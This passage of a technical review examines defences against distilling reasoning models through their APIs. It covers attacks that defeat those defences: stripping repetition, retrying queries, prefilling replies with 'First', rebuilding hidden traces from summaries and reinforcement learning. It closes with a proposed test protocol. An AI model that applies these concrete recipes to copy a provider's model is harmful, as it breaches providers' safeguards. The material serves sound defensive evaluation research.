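Javaheri and colleagues suggest that the students did worse because the defence had made their teacher worse. That may be true, but ADS also lowered students' scores this way in the other test. They accept that ADS can sometimes be effective. After RL, undefended traces raised students' scores by 3.6 points in this test and 0.3 in the other, so the defence held up in the test where the traces helped students more. The claim in the paper's title, that defences "easily break" after RL, is therefore too strong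 for ADS.

ADS still looks impractical on this evidence, mainly because it gives customers less accurate answers. Weaker settings did not harm the Llama student even before RL, and the weakest setting that harmed it also reduced the teacher's accuracy by a tenth.

### Rebuilding traces from summaries

The second defence that Javaheri and colleagues tested is to hide the trace and show a summary, as major providers do. Their attack uses a small, ordinary language model to write out a full solution from the summary, whereas trace inversion needs a specially trained model. The student then learns from the rebuilt solutions and goes through RL.

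They began with open models, so that they could compare the rebuilt traces with the real ones. The teacher was the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and the student was Llama-3.2-3B. The model that expanded the summaries was no larger than the student. In this table, "harder tests" is the average of Minerva Math and MATH-500 (accuracy in %):

| Distillation data | GSM8K, after fine-tuning | Harder tests, after fine-tuning | GSM8K, after RL | Harder tests, after RL |
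|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 2.9 | 40.7 | 16.1 |
| Full traces | 33.4 | 13.1 | 48.7 | 21.5 |
| Rebuilt traces | 24.0 | 10.4 | 36.7 | 21.8 |

On the harder tests, the rebuilt traces were clearly worse after fine-tuning but just as good after RL. On GSM8K they remained 12 points behind, and the student would have done better with RL alone. Javaheri and colleagues put more weight on the harder tests because distillers are likely to target difficult skills. A second round of distillation and RL, on harder questions, closed the gap on GSM8K but opened one of about 2 points on the harder tests. Rebuilt traces therefore recovered most of the benefit, though perhaps not all of it.

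Two control experiments show where the benefit came from. When the small model wrote solutions without seeing the summaries, distilling on those solutions added nothing after RL, so the useful information must have come from the summaries. Training directly on the summaries helped the student at first, but the advantage disappeared after RL, so the student needed worked steps, even if another model had filled them in.

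### The commercial models

Javaheri and colleagues then attacked Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6, using the summaries and answers that any customer can get. For comparison, they recovered the hidden traces of the Claude and GPT models through a weakness they reported to the companies. Google had already fixed this weakness in Gemini.

After reinforcement learning (RL), students trained on full traces averaged 20.7% on the harder tests with Claude as the teacher and 19.6% with GPT-5 mini, compared with 16.1% for RL alone. Students trained on rebuilt traces scored about the same as those trained on full ones. The Gemini experiment didn't include students trained on full traces, so we can't tell from it how much protection the summaries gave.

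One way these tests made the attack easier was that Claude's hidden traces were short, with a median length of only 175 tokens, so the summaries could omit little. For example, one problem is to find the number of orders in which a boy can eat three apples, two oranges and two bananas. The summaries from both Claude and GPT-5 mini give the formula, the numbers and the result of 210. Expanding that into a solution is far easier than reconstructing thousands of tokens of reasoning from a paragraph.

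The student may also have been too weak to reveal a difference. With full traces from Claude and GPT-5 mini, it scored about 29% across all three tests, less than the 30.5% it reached with the open Qwen teacher. Claude traces written with greater reasoning effort did improve the student slightly, so it had not reached an absolute limit, but a student that gains so little from a better teacher is a poor way to measure what a summary hides.

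### From small students to large ones

All successful summary attacks used the same student, Llama-3.2-3B. With Qwen2.5 students, the final scores were the same whether distillation had used full traces, rebuilt traces or nothing. Javaheri and colleagues suspect that these models improve under RL almost regardless of earlier training. The attack did not work with Gemma-2B or Falcon3-3B, which were too weak.

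They couldn't afford RL on anything larger than 3 billion parameters, and they avoided the providers' most capable models partly for safety reasons. Research on undefended data suggests that some of the pattern holds for somewhat larger students. Liu and colleagues ran RL on two 7-billion-parameter models that had learned from different amounts of distilled data. The gap between them on a competition mathematics test shrank from 6.6 points to 1.6, but the better-prepared model stayed ahead. In *Empowering Lightweight MLLMs with Reasoning via Long CoT SFT* (2025), fine-tuning on long reasoning before RL raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model for text and images from 41.3 to 43.4. Neither experiment included a defence, so they show only that RL reduces the advantage of better preparation without eliminating it.

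The tests also used mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. RL works the same way for much of programming, where software can run tests. It is harder to apply to legal advice or essay writing, which have no simple check, so a distiller copying those skills might be limited to what fine-tuning provides.

### What is a higher cost worth?

RL takes a lot of computing power. Kang and colleagues' runs took up to five days each, and the whole study used more than a million GPU-hours. However, if a distiller had planned to use RL anyway, the defence adds only the work of cleaning or expanding the traces, which Javaheri and colleagues consider small compared with RL.

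A defence could still make distillation less worthwhile by increasing the amount of RL the student needs. Suppose a company needs 100 days of computing to reach a certain score with RL alone, and 40 days if it starts from undefended traces. If starting from defended traces takes 50 days, distillation still halves the computing time. If it takes 95 days, distillation is hardly worthwhile, even though the final score is the same. Javaheri and colleagues compared the students' final scores, not how much RL each needed to reach a given score, so their results don't distinguish between these cases.

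Even a small increase might deter a group that can afford fine-tuning but not RL. It would matter much less to the large companies that providers have accused. Summaries are cheap for the provider and can also keep passwords and other private data in the hidden trace from leaking, so Javaheri and colleagues still see some value in them as a partial measure. The case for ADS is weaker because it gives every customer some wrong answers.

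### Can any readable trace be turned back into training data?

Javaheri and colleagues draw a much broader conclusion from these experiments. They argue that a language model can expand an altered reply into something close to the original trace if the reply carries the same meaning. An inexact copy is enough if it teaches the student to solve some new problems occasionally, because RL can then make those successes reliable. A provider could prevent this by removing some of the meaning, but customers would lose it too. Javaheri and colleagues expect defences based on subtle changes of wording to fail as well, just as many text watermarks disappear when someone rephrases the text.

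The experiments support this for short mathematical solutions that summaries describe almost completely. Ngo and Chattopadhyay's rewriting test supports it for changes of style, although they did not follow the test with RL. The claim about every possible defence still rests on argument alone.

The argument's weakest point is the assumption that a model can fill in whatever the altered reply leaves implicit. A small model can expand a formula for arranging fruit, but it may be unable to supply the missing step in a research-level proof, even if an expert reading the same summary would find the step obvious. The argument also fails if student models need parts of a trace that most readers don't, which is the assumption behind PART and TARS.

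The Llama result with ADS doesn't settle the question. RL did not undo the harm to the student, even though the altered traces kept most of the teacher's correct answers. But Javaheri and colleagues trained on those traces without first having a language model rewrite them.

They also expect the attack to work on agents, but did not test this. It is plausible because Kopiczko and colleagues got gains from commands and summaries, without rebuilt traces or any RL.

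## How should a defence be tested, and what may then be claimed for it?

Tests of the same defence can lead to opposite conclusions. On GSM8K, ADS did much less harm to a student that reweighted its traces than to a passive one, and in one set-up its milder versions had no remaining effect after RL. These results are compatible because the tests involved distillers with different capabilities. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, published by researchers at ETH Zurich in June 2026, proposes a common way to state what the distiller in a test can do, and shows how much conclusions about ADS depend on those capabilities.

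### Describing the distiller

The proposed threat model has three parts. The query budget $Q$ is the number of requests the distiller can send, and the data budget $D$ is the number of different prompts it has. A distiller with 5,000 problems and 20,000 requests can send each problem four times, but with only 2,000 requests it has to choose which problems to send. The interface profile $P$ describes what the API accepts and returns.

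Most experiments ask every question in a benchmark once, which makes $Q$ equal to $D$. Real distillers have no reason to ask only once, because repeating a question is cheaper than finding a good new one. Zhang and colleagues paid under 2 cents per answer when they queried GPT-5.4 mini. The provider can lower $Q$ with usage limits and bans, and the distiller can raise it by opening more accounts.

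The interface profile covers three stages:

- **Input.** Some APIs let customers set the temperature or write the first words of the model's reply, which is called prefilling. DeepSeek offers prefilling, while Anthropic removed it starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.
- **Processing by the provider.** The provider may filter, shorten or summarise the reply. A leak of the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, also revealed a mechanism that adds descriptions of non-existent tools to the model's instructions, presumably to spoil the output as training data.
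- **Output.** The API may return only text, or token probabilities and tool calls as well.

The Zurich researchers measure a distiller's effort only by its prompts and queries. They exclude all local computation, including cleaning the data and training the student, because the provider has no control over it. This is a cautious assumption for a provider, although a month of RL would certainly be an expense for the distiller.

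The description leaves out some resources that a complete threat model should list. Retrying wrong answers requires the distiller to know which answers are wrong, reweighting requires good solutions to some held-out problems, and rewriting the traces requires another capable model.

### Cleaning and retrying

For their case study, the Zurich researchers kept the models, training settings and 5,231 GSM8K prompts of the original ADS experiment. They concentrated on five defence strengths at which the teacher still scored at least 70%, a generous threshold for a usable teacher given that it scored about 90% undefended.

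Their main attack is a program that deletes repeated text from each trace in three passes. It reduces any run of five or more identical characters to one, removes consecutive duplicate lines, and collapses repeated phrases of up to six tokens. The method is crude enough to turn 100000 into 10, but it suits the damage that ADS does. In one trace, the teacher correctly works out that Larry spends 72 minutes a day on his dog, then fills line after line with "xD". The program removes the repetition and keeps the solution.

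Without this step, students at the higher strengths did worse than their undistilled baseline, so a distiller would have discarded the data. With it, students beat the baseline at all five strengths. The distiller needed no extra queries and no knowledge of how ADS works.

The researchers compared this with other ways of cleaning the traces:

| Cleaning method | Effect on the student |
|---|---|
| Deleting repetition, then tokens that GPT-4o mini marks as noise | Loses about as many points as the teacher does |
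| Rewriting by the untrained student model | Similar at first, then levels off at about 40% accuracy |
| Deleting repetition and inserting words such as "hmm" and "wait" | Little better than deleting repetition alone |
| Deleting repetition, then improbable tokens | Worse than deleting repetition alone |
| Discarding traces with wrong answers | Very small improvement |

GPT-4o mini could only delete tokens, so it couldn't add mathematics of its own. Checking answers helped surprisingly little (last row), possibly because many ADS traces reach the right answer but still contain a lot of nonsense.

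A distiller with one query per prompt can also save some queries for questions the teacher got wrong, but must then leave other questions unasked. Saving queries this way made almost no difference once the researchers deleted the repetition.

Larger budgets helped much more. The researchers raised $Q$ from $D$ to $4D$ and allowed up to two retries per question, starting again from the beginning if queries were left over. At the three lowest strengths, a budget of $2D$ brought the student almost back to the level it reached with ordinary temperature sampling. A budget of $4D$ is only 20,924 queries, about a seventh of the smallest campaign in Anthropic's February report.

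### The matched-utility budget

The right value of $Q$ is a matter of judgement, but the defence itself suggests a minimum. If ADS makes the teacher wrong more often, an honest customer will have to ask some questions again. The Zurich researchers argue that a test should allow the distiller at least as many queries as that customer would need, and call this the matched-utility budget. If $p_i$ is the chance that one reply to prompt $i$ is correct, and attempts are independent, it comes to

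$$Q = \sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac{1}{p_i}$$

Suppose a defended teacher scores 70%. If every prompt had a 70% chance of success, a customer would need an average of 1.43 attempts per prompt. If half the prompts had a 95% chance and the other half 45%, the teacher would still score 70%, but the average would rise to 1.64 attempts, or about 8,560 queries for 5,231 prompts. A few hard prompts can therefore greatly increase the number of queries needed.

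The researchers estimated the average only from prompts that the teacher solved within 16 attempts, which were at least 90% of all prompts at the five main strengths. Leaving out the unsolved prompts makes the budget too small. That budget still brought the student close to full recovery at the higher strengths, although the researchers interpolated this result between the budgets they had tested. With ordinary temperature sampling, the same procedure barely changed the student's score, so the retries must have helped mainly by replacing traces that ADS had damaged.

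An advantage of the budget is that a provider cannot make a defence look better by making the service worse, since every extra error gives the distiller more queries. The comparison with an honest customer is imperfect because GSM8K comes with answers, so the simulated distiller always knew when to retry. A customer who already knew the answer would have little reason to ask, and one who doesn't know it may accept a wrong reply without retrying.

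### A single opening word

The researchers then made one change to the interface, letting the distiller prefill each reply with the word "First". This raised the student's accuracy by about 5 percentage points at every budget. At the larger budgets, the student recovered almost completely at all five strengths.

The word "First" works because it makes the teacher more certain of what comes next, and ADS has most influence where the teacher is uncertain. At a temperature of 0.6, ADS reverses the order of two tokens if the difference between their weighted penalties exceeds the difference between their log-probabilities divided by 0.6. The penalties must differ by more than about 0.37 if the teacher gives the tokens probabilities of 0.50 and 0.40, but by more than about 5.8 if it gives them 0.95 and 0.03. The researchers' measurements are consistent with this explanation, as the teacher's later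 predictions were more concentrated after "First" and ADS changed the top token less often.

Removing prefill may not remove the weakness entirely. The paper suggests that any input which makes the teacher more certain would weaken ADS in a similar way, and a customer could ask for replies that begin with "First". The paper does not test such a request. A provider should repeat its tests whenever it changes the API, because a new input option could undo a defence that has not itself changed.

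### What the student's score should be compared with

A defence can only take away what distillation would have added. The share that the student keeps is

$$R = \frac{S_{\text{attack}} - S_{\text{base}}}{S_{\text{normal}} - S_{\text{base}}}$$

where $S_{\text{attack}}$ is the student's score after the best attack on the defended traces, $S_{\text{normal}}$ is its score with undefended traces, and $S_{\text{base}}$ is its score without the teacher. If these are 52%, 60% and 40%, the student has kept 60% of the benefit.

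The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion. Allouah and colleagues trained a passive Llama-3.2-3B student on ADS traces from GSM8K. If the baseline is the 0.76% they measured before training, the student kept 59% of the benefit of distillation. If it is the 43.5% that Dao and colleagues measured for the same model, distillation made the student 9 points worse. Scoring methods probably explain most of the difference between the two baselines. Diao and colleagues acknowledge that giving their models no worked examples lowered the starting scores below those published elsewhere.

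A student trained only on questions and final answers is another useful baseline. In tests by Allouah and colleagues, this training raised the Llama student's score on MATH from 1.0% to 11.3%, while training on reasoning output from Gemini 3 Flash Preview raised it to 12.1%. Even a defence that made Gemini's reasoning worthless would therefore have reduced the gain by less than one percentage point. If the distiller can run RL, the test also needs a student trained by RL alone.

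The defended teacher should be compared with a teacher that loses the same accuracy through a higher temperature, and the distiller should have the same budget and data-cleaning tools against both. Otherwise, the success of an attack that helps with any poor data may be mistaken for a weakness in the defence.

### What the customer loses

Teacher accuracy can hide what customers lose, as it did with the rewritten traces that had a median length of two words. The scale that Allouah and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 measures how well a person could check each trace:

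| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | The reader can find no reasoning to check |
| 2 | A few checkable steps, mixed with a lot of other text |
| 3 | The main steps are clear, but some lack support or the reader must skip irrelevant text |
| 4 | The reader can check nearly every step |
| 5 | The reader can check every step without guessing |

To measure how well Claude agreed with the person who rated 30 of the traces, the researchers used quadratic-weighted kappa:

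$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

$O_{ij}$ is the share of traces that the person scored $i$ and Claude scored $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected if the two sets of scores were paired at random. A two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement, and here it was 0.76.

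That is good agreement, but it comes from one person and few traces. Kappa also tends to be higher when the traces vary widely in quality, and a page of repeated tokens is easy to score as a 1. The result is weaker evidence that Claude can tell a 4 from a 5, which it would need to do to judge a defence that does subtle damage.

Ratings from different papers are not interchangeable either. *Hiding in Plain Sight* also uses a five-point scale, but has its judge, Qwen3 8B, rate whether the trace is well written and well reasoned, not whether a reader could check each step against the problem. Planting an error in some traces and measuring how often people find it would be a more direct test than either rating.

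Testers should also report how much a defence slows generation. Published figures for ADS on GSM8K range from about twice the normal generation time to about 3.5 times. Longer replies explain part of the difference, so testers should report time both per token and per reply.

### Whether the distiller would notice

The best measure of detectability is how well a detector separates defended from undefended text at a stated false-alarm rate. Average distances between the two are less informative. A simple detector may be enough. *Hiding in Plain Sight* reports that an ordinary file-compression program shrank normal MATH traces to 38% of their original size, ADS traces to 22% and traces edited by TARS to 51%. ADS traces compress more than normal ones because they are repetitive. The weaker compression of TARS traces may be partly due to their length, since short texts generally compress less.

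These are averages, and individual traces will overlap. A distiller may also have no undefended traces from the same teacher to compare with. But it may not need to identify every damaged trace. Deleting repetition worked against ADS without having to determine which traces were defended.

### How much is due to chance

Small differences between defences could often be due to chance. For example, the 2-point gap between ADS and PoE against an adaptive student on GSM8K has a standard error of about 1.9 points over three seeds. Halving that error would take about twelve seeds.

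Each repeat of an experiment should sample new traces and train a new student on them. A new sample can be better or worse than the last, and training several students on one set of traces hides this variation. Many results in this field come from a single run.

### Why published numbers are hard to compare

The strength $\lambda$ of ADS looks like a setting that other researchers could copy. These GSM8K results all come from the same 7-billion-parameter teacher:

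| Source | Proxy size | Strength | Teacher accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savani and colleagues | 3B | 0.0036 | 70.8 |
| Savani and colleagues | 3B | 0.0065 | 28.4 |
| Allouah and colleagues | 3B | 0.052 | 82.1 |
| Allouah and colleagues | 1.5B | 0.052 | 21.4 |
| *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* | 3B | 0.107 | at least 70 |
| *Hiding in Plain Sight* | 3B | 0.08 | 38.6 |
| *Hiding in Plain Sight* | 3B | 0.11 | 26.5 |

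Two papers use the same teacher and proxy, but at a strength of about 0.11, the teacher scores at least 70% in one and 26.5% in the other.

The most likely cause is a scoring method called answer forcing. When the teacher stops or reaches the length limit, the software adds the heading "Final Answer" and an opening bracket, then gives the teacher another 32 tokens to fill in the answer. A trace that has collapsed into repetition can therefore still score a point. Savani and colleagues introduced this method for ADS, and the Zurich researchers adopted it. *Hiding in Plain Sight* does not say whether it used answer forcing for its GSM8K teacher.

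Several details fit this explanation. Undefended teachers score about the same in all the papers, between 87% and 91%, as expected if they nearly always finish their answers. The gap appears only with ADS, which often prevents the teacher from finishing. On MATH, 87.7% of the ADS traces in *Hiding in Plain Sight* reached the limit of 2,048 tokens. Answer forcing also affected the students there, and raised the score of one trained on ADS traces from 5.8% to 7.9%.

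The limits on reply length also differed. The original experiment stopped GSM8K replies at 1,024 tokens. The limit in *Hiding in Plain Sight* must have been higher, because its ADS replies differed in length from the normal ones by 1,289 tokens on average. But a higher limit should help a teacher finish its replies, so this difference alone is unlikely to explain the lower score.

A difference in the size of the penalties could also be responsible. ADS multiplies $\lambda$ by a quantity that grows with the gradient of the proxy's loss. With the same $\lambda$, a program that sums the loss over many examples will therefore produce a much stronger defence than one that averages it. Such a difference may explain why the strengths printed by Savani and colleagues are about 30 times smaller than those of the Zurich researchers. In the table, the teacher's score falls from 71% to 28% when the strength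 is less than doubled, so even a modest difference in scale could account for the whole gap. However, a strength of 0.08 on MATH lowered the teacher's score by less than a point both in *Hiding in Plain Sight* and in the tests by Allouah and colleagues. Scoring one set of traces with and without answer forcing would settle the question.

Accuracy without answer forcing is closer to what a customer experiences, unless the provider builds answer forcing into its service. Teacher accuracy is also a better basis than $\lambda$ for comparing defences, provided that everyone measures it in the same way. At $\lambda = 0.05$, the teacher used by Javaheri and colleagues lost 30% of its accuracy, while the one used by Allouah and colleagues lost about 6% at nearly the same strength.

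Closely copying the original experimental setup makes results comparable. Li and colleagues adopted the original answer forcing, length limit, test set and training settings, and averaged five runs. With no defence, their teacher and student both came within 1.5 points of the original scores. Allouah and colleagues used three passes over the training data instead of four, among other changes, and their undefended student scored about 8 points below the original.

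### One adequate test

Suppose a provider wants to protect a mathematics model with PoE and expects distillers to use students of up to 8 billion parameters. The following test would support a claim about that case:

1. **Check that there is something to protect.** Train two students of about that size, from different model families and neither of them the proxy, on undefended traces. Continue only if each gains at least 10 points over the best score it reaches without the teacher, whether from worked examples, bare answers or RL.
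2. **Fix the defence.** Choose the proxy, mixing weight, temperature and length limit before seeing any student's results. Score the teacher on replies exactly as customers receive them.
3. **State the threat model.** Give the distiller 5,000 problems with known answers, and 20,000 queries or the matched-utility budget, whichever is larger. The API returns only text. Customers can set the temperature but cannot prefill replies.
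4. **Prepare the comparisons.** Collect traces on the same terms from the undefended teacher and from one whose temperature is high enough to lower its accuracy by the same amount.
5. **Try several attacks.** Train on everything, delete repetition, replace wrong answers, reweight the traces, rewrite them with an open model, and combine the methods that work. Use held-out problems to pick the best attack for each student and each kind of trace, so that luck on the test problems cannot influence the choice.
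6. **Repeat the best attacks.** Run each five times with new traces and new seeds, then continue with RL. Report $R$ before and after RL, with a margin of error.
7. **Test the traces on people.** Plant errors in 100 defended and 100 undefended traces, and compare how many the readers find. Report generation time as well.

With two students, three kinds of trace and six attacks, the search takes 36 fine-tuning runs. Repeating the best attack five times for each of the six combinations of student and trace takes 30 more, whereas repeating every attack five times would take 180. RL requires far more computation, and a team without the resources to run it should limit its claim to distillers who also lack them.

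The provider should also decide in advance what counts as success. It might require the student to keep less than a quarter of the benefit, even at the top of the margin of error. Suppose the baseline score is 40%, undefended traces raise it to 60%, and the best attack reaches 47% with a margin of 2 points. The student has then kept between 25% and 45% of the benefit, so the defence fails.

### Three claims

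A claim of robustness should name the attack and the conditions. The existing evidence supports this one, if "robust" means that the student ends up no better than its undistilled baseline:

> At a strength that lowers the teacher's GSM8K score by about 20 points, ADS is robust against a passive Llama-3.2-3B student that sees only the teacher's text output and gets one query per prompt.

Savani and colleagues found this, and Dao and colleagues found something similar, with a slightly larger loss to the teacher. The claim is of little use to providers because few of them could accept that loss, and few distillers would leave the repetition in.

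The evidence contradicts a broader claim:

> ADS is robust against a distiller who deletes repetition and retries wrong answers, under a text-only interface with four queries per prompt.

In the Zurich experiments, the student recovered most of its accuracy under these conditions whenever the teacher still scored at least 70%. At much higher defence strengths, extra queries made little difference, but the teacher was also useless to customers.

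For a third claim, there is no direct evidence either way:

> TARS is robust against a distiller who uses a language model to fill in the deleted sentences, under a text-only interface with four queries per prompt.

The published test supports only the much narrower claim that choosing among four replies and removing repetition, each tried in one training run, did not help a Gemma student with 1 billion parameters on MATH.
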